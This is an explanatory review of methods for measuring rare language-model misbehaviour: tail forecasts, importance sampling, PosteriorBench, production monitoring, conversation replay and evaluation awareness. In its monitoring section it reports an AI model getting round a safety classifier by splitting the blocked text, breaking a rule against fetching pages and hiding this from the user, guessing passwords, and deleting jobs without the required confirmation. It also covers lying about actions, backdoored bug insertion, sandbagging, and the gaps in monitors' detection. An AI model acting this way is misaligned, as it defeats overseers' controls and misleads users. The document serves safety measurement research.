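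Small changes in wording can also greatly change the estimated risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used another model to reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful reply rose from roughly one in eight million to 28% in the worst rewording. An evaluation set written in one style could therefore have a very different tail risk from the same requests worded by thousands of users.

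Even when evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, a small evaluation set may lack a rare kind of prompt that a large deployment contains. In an example from Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that an algorithm had optimised against it. An evaluation set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the evaluation set contains none, the line is fitted only to ordinary prompts, and the forecast is too low. A better fitting method would not solve this if the scores on common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

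They also tested the forecast on real messages to chatbots from the WildChat collection that its moderation data marks as toxic. The score was the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the median forecast, with no steady trend by model size. This is the most direct test of the method on natural prompts, but it's a harsh one because each evaluation set had only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest set in the original study. The ten highest scores therefore made up almost a quarter of the data and hardly count as an extreme tail.

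Using 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts from WildChat, Schwarzer and Niekum found the opposite error, forecasts that were too high, on four of five other scores, including reply length and a classifier's toxicity rating. They suspect that three of the four, including these two, have a ceiling, so the true curve flattens while the forecast line keeps rising, but their further checks were too noisy to confirm this.

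According to their mathematical analysis, some of the error is noise from having only ten points. The usual way of assigning a rarity to each point also makes the line slightly too steep, which biases forecasts upwards. That may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only 34% of the time rather than half the time. The remaining error depends on the shape of the tail, which differs between models and behaviours, so a developer who has seen the method work for one behaviour can't assume that it will work for another.

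A mismatch between evaluation and deployment queries also makes forecasts less accurate. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew their evaluation sets only from the mildest family of password prompts and their deployment sets from the others, the squared error grew from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two populations of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their highest scores, if the deployment is large enough.

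They propose training the model until the forecast is right. In the password game, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold on passwords not used in training and made leaks far less likely. On toxic WildChat prompts, earlier runs left the models giving unusable replies, but a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. A model trained this way would therefore need separate tests of the same behaviour.

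### What it takes to measure one probability

The method also requires an elicitation probability for every evaluation query, and small probabilities are hard to obtain. A developer can compute the exact probability of one fixed sentence from the model's token probabilities, but a harmful answer can take many other forms. *Estimating Tail Risks* criticises the forecasting study for using the fixed sentence's probability as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer. An outside evaluator who receives only the model's text can't compute this stand-in.

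Another way to estimate elicitation probability is to sample each query many times. With 100 replies, a query whose elicitation probability is 0.1% will produce no harmful reply about 90% of the time. Its estimated probability is then zero, which has no finite score, so the query drops out of the fit. Because of this problem, Jones and colleagues increased the number of replies per query from 100 to 500 when fewer than ten queries on a topic produced any harmful reply.

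In the bank's example, the tenth-riskiest message has a 0.01% chance of producing a disclosure, so the tester would need about 100,000 replies to see ten disclosures. Doing this for all 1,000 messages would take 100 million replies. The tester could instead use those replies to test 100 million different messages once each and observe the aggregate risk without extrapolating. Repeated sampling for a forecast therefore only makes sense if the tester can stop early on messages that are clearly not among the riskiest, as Jones and colleagues suggest, or can measure small probabilities with fewer replies.

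### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

*Importance sampling* is a standard way to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. The evaluator samples from an altered version of the model that shows the behaviour more often, and then gives each reply a weight that corrects for the alteration:

estimated probability = average of h(y) × p(y)/q(y),

where h(y) is 1 if reply y shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, p(y) is the probability of that reply under the original model, and q(y) its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model discloses a balance in 20 of 100 replies, and each of those replies is 1,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.02%. The original model would need 5,000 replies on average to disclose one balance.

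*Estimating Tail Risks* makes the altered model by *steering*, which changes the numbers inside the network while it runs. For harmful requests, the researchers weaken the pattern that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. They then blend the steered model with the original to keep its replies realistic. On 313 harmful requests and five open models, estimates from 1,000 steered samples mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Steering also needed far fewer samples than ordinary sampling to estimate rates of sycophancy and made-up facts.

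The comparison can only check probabilities high enough to measure with 10,000 ordinary samples. At a probability of 0.01%, those samples contain one harmful reply on average, and the researchers left out every request that produced none. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, far too low to check this way.

They also used their estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries, and the predictions were close. But they randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, with 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment, so the evaluation set contained other rewordings of most deployment queries, and the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large. This supports using better probability estimates in a forecast, but it hardly tests extrapolation. Steering requires access to the model's weights, so only developers can use it on closed models.

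Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) started much of this work. They compared importance sampling over prompts with extrapolation from the model's activations as ways to estimate how often a model that always picks its most likely token would output one particular token, given prompts from an artificial distribution. Elicitation probabilities are different because they concern random replies to one fixed query, so a full account of deployment risk needs both kinds of probability.

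Several methods from 2026 extend the idea. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* presents a method for estimating the probability of individual rare events, and suggests using the estimates as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes ways of generating rare outputs and estimating their probability and error. Its experiments study the readability of text from a small story-writing model, not safety. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* introduces RARETRAP, which estimates how often prompts from a specified distribution lead to a behaviour, without needing access to the model's internals.

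This approach differs from ordinary searches for attacks because it uses an explicit distribution. An attack search can find a prompt that breaks the model, but it can't measure how often such prompts occur. Jones and colleagues add that a search may turn up failures too rare to matter and still miss failures of a type it didn't target.

### PosteriorBench and the simple baseline

By November 2026, researchers had proposed many ways to build a sampler that seeks out rare outputs, but had tested them in different settings. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared them on the same tasks in *PosteriorBench*. They worked mostly with a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and generated 50 million short replies to each of 20 real user prompts, one billion in total. They labelled each reply by text matching for seven harmless or mildly unwanted behaviours, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or repeating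 a word three times in a row. They then chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with probabilities from about 0.001% to 10%.

With so many replies, the researchers know what the model's rare outputs look like. A good sampler should produce the same outputs in the same proportions, only far more often. The benchmark requires the behaviour in at least 10% of the sampler's replies and then measures two kinds of mismatch. One is large if the sampler misses forms of the behaviour that the original model produces, and the other is large if it produces forms that the original would almost never write. Both are KL divergences, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and a perfect score is zero. The benchmark measures a method's compute by the number of times it has to run the model.

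The methods that need the fewest model runs, which use a special system prompt or steer the model, stopped improving after about 100,000 runs and remained far from the true distribution. The simple baseline is to sample the original model until it has produced enough examples of the behaviour, then fine-tune it on them. This baseline overtook the prompting and steering methods only after about a million runs, but it continued to improve. None of the five more elaborate training methods from earlier research beat it with the same number of runs, except for a slight advantage on one of the two measures, which was within the margin of error.

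On one swearing task, fine-tuning with 3.7 million runs scored 3.1 and 4.3 on the two measures. The best system prompt, which used 19,000 runs, scored about 25 on both. Steering scored 50 and 47. The steered model swore, but its text was mostly gibberish.

The result is discouraging because the baseline depends on examples that evaluators lack. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 replies, collecting 300 examples takes about 30 million replies. Xun and colleagues conclude that no method they tested both took little compute and stayed faithful to the original model.

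Steering also did worse here than *Estimating Tail Risks* would suggest. It reached the 10% requirement on 12 of the 21 tasks and failed every time on the other nine. Success depended more on which behaviour was being tested than on how rare it was. Steering always worked for swearing and never for mentions of goblins or ChatGPT. Harmful requests may be easier because the evaluator only has to weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

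Xun and colleagues then used each sampler to estimate the probability of the behaviour, with 960 replies per estimate. Fine-tuning at its largest budget was wrong by a factor of about four on average, and the best system-prompt methods by factors of roughly 20 to 90. Samplers that matched the original model poorly mostly gave estimates that were too low, because they missed some of the ways the behaviour occurs.

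For a single prompt, counting failures in ordinary replies may still be the best way to estimate how likely they are. At its largest budget, the fine-tuning baseline draws nearly three million ordinary replies to find its training examples. Even for a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000, these would contain about 28 examples, enough to estimate the probability to within about 20% by counting. A fine-tuned sampler is more useful for studying what the failures look like, because it can produce thousands more of them.

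The benchmark may also make the problem look easier than it is. Xun and colleagues tested two behaviours that needed another language model to detect them, in replies of up to 2,048 tokens: directly encouraging a user to commit suicide and falsely claiming to have a human body. Both occurred more than once in 5,000 replies, yet every method did worse on them than on the main tasks. Even an explicit instruction to encourage suicide produced the behaviour in fewer than 10% of replies.

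## Rare behaviours found by monitoring real use

Forecasts and specialised samplers make up for samples that an evaluator doesn't have the resources to draw. Once people use a model for their own work, the samples already exist and the developer only has to check them. Anthropic's employees used Claude Opus 5 before its release in July 2026, while automated monitors checked what it did.

In the model's system card, Anthropic reports that these monitors found occasional attempts to bypass network restrictions or safety classifiers (programs that block risky actions). They also found rarer attempts to get into a service illegitimately. Such attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, about as often as with Claude Mythos 5.

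In one case, a classifier wrongly blocked a code change by an early version of Opus 5. The model ran the classifier itself, repeatedly split the blocked text to find the part that had triggered it, and worked around that part. A near-final version had instructions not to fetch web pages with command-line tools, but it reasoned its way past the rule, fetched a page that way and did not tell the user. Another early version lost its login to a service and guessed common passwords. Anthropic's view is that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases and had no separate goal.

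### What the 0.01% counts

A completion is one stretch of model output, and an agent produces one at every step of a task. If a task takes 200 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of containing an attempt, about 2% of tasks contain at least one. The share is lower if attempts are concentrated in a few difficult tasks.

Anthropic does not state how many completions it monitored, but it describes at least five attempts to get round restrictions. Five events are fewer than 0.01% of completions only if Anthropic monitored more than 50,000. For the earlier Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model lied about reckless actions or tried to hide them in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. Since this happened at least once, Anthropic must have monitored more than 500,000 completions.

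"Fewer than 0.01%" is too coarse to show a trend. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives the same limit for that model's attempts to get round restrictions. Opus 5 could have made such attempts five times as often, or a fifth as often, with both models still under the limit. The monitored traffic has also changed, because Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other forms of agent use by its staff (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

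The 0.01% is also not purely a rate for real use, because the monitored traffic included some evaluation transcripts. The password guessing happened during an evaluation. The rest of the traffic came from people at an AI company, whose requests differ from the public's.

A test before release would probably have missed behaviour this rare. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance of seeing at least one attempt in the same kind of work is 10% with 1,000 samples, 63% with 10,000 and 95% with 30,000. Anthropic's behavioural audit of Opus 5 had about 3,200 sessions, for which the chance is 27%.

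The audit did find a related behaviour, because its scenarios are more tempting than ordinary work. In one session, a system message reminded Opus 5 that it needed the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn before deleting data. The model decided that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough and deleted 120 jobs. An audit can show that a model sometimes ignores explicit limits, but monitoring is needed to measure how often it does so in ordinary work.

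Monitoring can also catch behaviour that tests never trigger. As an exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit did not detect this model, but the monitors detect its harmful behaviour when it occurs. Anthropic adds that its current internal use would not trigger the behaviour, so monitoring would not catch it unless employees changed how they worked.

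### False alarms and missed cases

People can't read hundreds of thousands of completions, so language models screen them first. If 0.01% of a million completions contain the behaviour, there are 100 real cases. A model acting as judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest raises about 1,000 false alarms, ten for each real case. The table assumes that the judge catches 72% of the real cases, the share of artificial examples of misaligned reasoning that one of Anthropic's monitors caught.

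| Share of innocent completions the judge flags | False alarms per million completions | Real cases caught | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 72 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 72 | 7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 72 | 42% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 72 | 88% |

Anthropic used two monitors for Mythos Preview, both based on Claude Opus 4.6. One reads only the model's output and covers most employees' work with the common agent scaffolds. The other also reads the prompt. It covers a quarter of the outputs in which an agent takes an action in those scaffolds, small samples of other traffic, and everything the first monitor flags. The monitors flag between 0.3% and 1.2% of internal traffic, depending on the monitor and its version. If attempts to get round restrictions occur in 0.01% of completions, those attempts account for at most one flag in 30.

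A second stage discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts. Software then summarises the rest, and researchers read around 50 transcripts a week. The filtering removes false alarms but can also remove real cases. For example, Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitors flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it focuses on more dangerous behaviour.

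Anthropic also planted five transcripts of harmful behaviour in a day's traffic, and the second stage found four. With five transcripts, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 28% to 99.5%. If the detection rate is 80%, the true rate of misbehaviour is 1.25 times the measured rate, and if it is 28%, 3.5 times.

An evaluator might hope to skip the human review and correct the raw figures instead. If the judge catches a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, a true rate p produces a flagged rate of

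m = p × s + (1 − p) × f, and therefore p = (m − f) / (s − f).

This works for common behaviours but fails for rare ones. With p = 0.01%, s = 90% and f = 0.1%, the judge flags 0.109% of completions. An evaluator who estimates f as 0.09% would calculate a true rate of 0.02%, and one who estimates it as 0.11% would calculate zero. Measuring f to within a tenth of its value would take about 100,000 human-checked completions. Reading the 1,090 flagged completions in every million takes far less work.

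Reviewing flagged completions does not find the cases the judge missed. If a judge catches 72% of cases and the true rate is 0.01%, only about one unflagged completion in 36,000 contains a real case, too few to find by reading at random. Developers therefore measure detection with planted examples, and the detection rate depends on which examples they use. The monitor that caught 72% of the artificial reasoning passages caught 96% of stealthy sabotage attempts from a benchmark. Anthropic expects its monitoring to catch most kinds of misaligned action by a coding agent, but not strategic sandbagging, so the absence of sandbagging in the Opus 5 monitoring results rules out very little.

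Anthropic argues that a rare attack would still be detected because a model willing to do harm would probably try more than once. If it acts with the same small probability at each of many opportunities, the chance of exactly one attempt is never above about 37%, so it is more likely to make either no attempts or at least two. A monitor with a 72% detection rate would have a 92% chance of catching at least one of two attempts. This assumes that detecting one attempt is independent of detecting the other, which wouldn't be true if the model used the same undetectable method both times.

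### Replaying real conversations through a new model

Monitoring measures a model only after people have started to use it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed old ChatGPT conversations through OpenAI's newer models to get similar figures before release (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). The work follows a December 2025 post on production evaluations by three of the researchers.

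The researchers pick a random user message from a recent conversation, keep everything up to that point and delete the old model's reply. The new model writes a reply, and a GPT-5 grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of flagged replies is the forecast for the rate after release, when the same grader checks real replies. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It excluded business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe ordinary chat.

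For GPT-5.4, the researchers replayed conversations from GPT-5.2. They finalised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes, and later corrected two errors in the comparison figures. The table gives flagged replies per 100,000 for some categories.

| Behaviour | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 127 | 322 | 268 |
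| Lying about tools | 198 | 207 | 65 |
| Hateful content | 25 | 39 | 18 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35 | 11 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 16 | 16 | 25 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

Replay forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The tail forecasts of harmful sentences by Jones and colleagues were off by a factor of 50 on average, but replay estimates ordinary rates from large samples and doesn't extrapolate beyond them. The worst replay forecast, 21 times too low, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the product.

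Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 did about as well on average as replay (p = 0.66), and gave a smaller error in nine of the 20 categories. Replay is more useful when rates change. It beat the simpler forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts. Across the releases, 13 rates of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven. The two methods disagreed on five, and replay was right each time. If the methods were equally accurate, a split this uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time (two-sided). Three of the five concerned extremist content, which the difficult prompts scored as 0.0% unsafe for every model,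 although the rate in real use rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Even so, 200,000 conversations is a small sample for the rarest categories. A rate of 1.3 per 100,000 corresponds to two or three replies, so chance alone could change the forecast severalfold. Grader errors matter less here than in Anthropic's monitoring because the same grader checks replies before and after release, and a constant error cancels out of the comparison. A low measured rate also limits how many false alarms there can be. If the grader flags 4.6 replies in 100,000 for extremism, at most 4.6 in 100,000 are false alarms, whereas the 322 replies flagged for made-up facts could include many.

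The researchers also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed, and found none. They assume that their search detects anything that occurs at least ten times, and they allow a total error of 5% across up to ten unknown kinds, or 0.5% for each. A behaviour expected to occur 20 times has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, so the search excludes rates above 20 in 700,000, or 0.00286%. This limit is almost seven times the 3/n bound, which holds only if the search would detect a single case. At the limit, each kind would still occur about 286 times in ten million replies. The evidence for the search's sensitivity is also thin. The search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is one fairly common behaviour.

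Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replay won't find the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. They suggest choosing riskier conversations to replay, then correcting the estimated failure rate for that selection, as importance sampling does.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. The researchers took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex and had another model simulate the results of tool calls. A judge comparing the simulated and real sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had aids such as a copy of the original code.

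Outside evaluators have no access to private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 through each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. OpenAI writes that there was little reason to expect this to work, since people had chosen to share those chats and uses of AI have changed since then. For misaligned behaviours, the average error was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could see the model's reasoning and 3.1 when it could not, as would be the case for an outside evaluator. That difference could be chance.

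### Evaluation awareness

Replay also addresses *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which Apollo found in several models. OpenAI notes that models are getting better at recognising tests. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in real conversations, in replays and in two sets of alignment tests. One set tests for scheming and the other for *reward hacking*, which means exploiting loopholes to get a better score.

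| Source of the transcripts | Samples (approximate) | A separate GPT-5.2 detector classified it as a test | The model's reasoning revealed awareness of an alignment test | The model reasoned about how it is overseen or graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 300,000 | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 224,000 to 300,000 | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Scheming tests | 10,000 | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
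| Reward-hacking tests | 1,000 | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |

Nearly all of the 26.8% comes from one scheming test, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 44%. Eight of the 15 scheming tests had a rate of zero, so the overall figure is not typical of them. But the detector recognised almost every transcript from all 15, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still be able to identify one.

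Anthropic treats internal use as its main protection against this problem and calls such data "inherently immune" to it, which is probably too strong. When Opus 5 broke the rule about fetching web pages, Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal states suggested that it was considering how a grader would see the action, even though it was not in training. Real use can prompt such thoughts too, though judging by the table, it does so far less often than tests.

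Opus 5 voiced suspicion of being tested less often than three other recent Claude models, but the decline did not continue in later models. Help Net Security reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voice such suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. According to cheema, suspicion shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

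Cheema objects that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how this changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in size or direction. Anthropic did try to measure the effect for Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal patterns associated with suspicion of a test and repeating parts of the audit. The model then cooperated with misuse somewhat more often, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic concedes it has no direct evidence that this method would expose misalignment that appears only when a model believes a situation is real.

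More samples can't correct for a difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use, and they can make a wrong answer look more certain. For example, a model might misbehave 0.1% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of test samples and 5% of real conversations, it misbehaves in 0.01% of test samples and 0.095% of real conversations. The table shows the most likely test results.

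| Test samples | Cases of misbehaviour | 95% interval | Does the interval include the rate in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | up to 0.30% | yes |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0003% to 0.056% | no |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% to 0.018% | no |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.008% to 0.012% | no |

Only the evaluator with 1,000 samples gets an interval that includes the true rate in use, because that sample is too small to exclude it. Replaying 100,000 real conversations would instead produce about 95 cases, if the replays made the model suspicious no more often than real use does.
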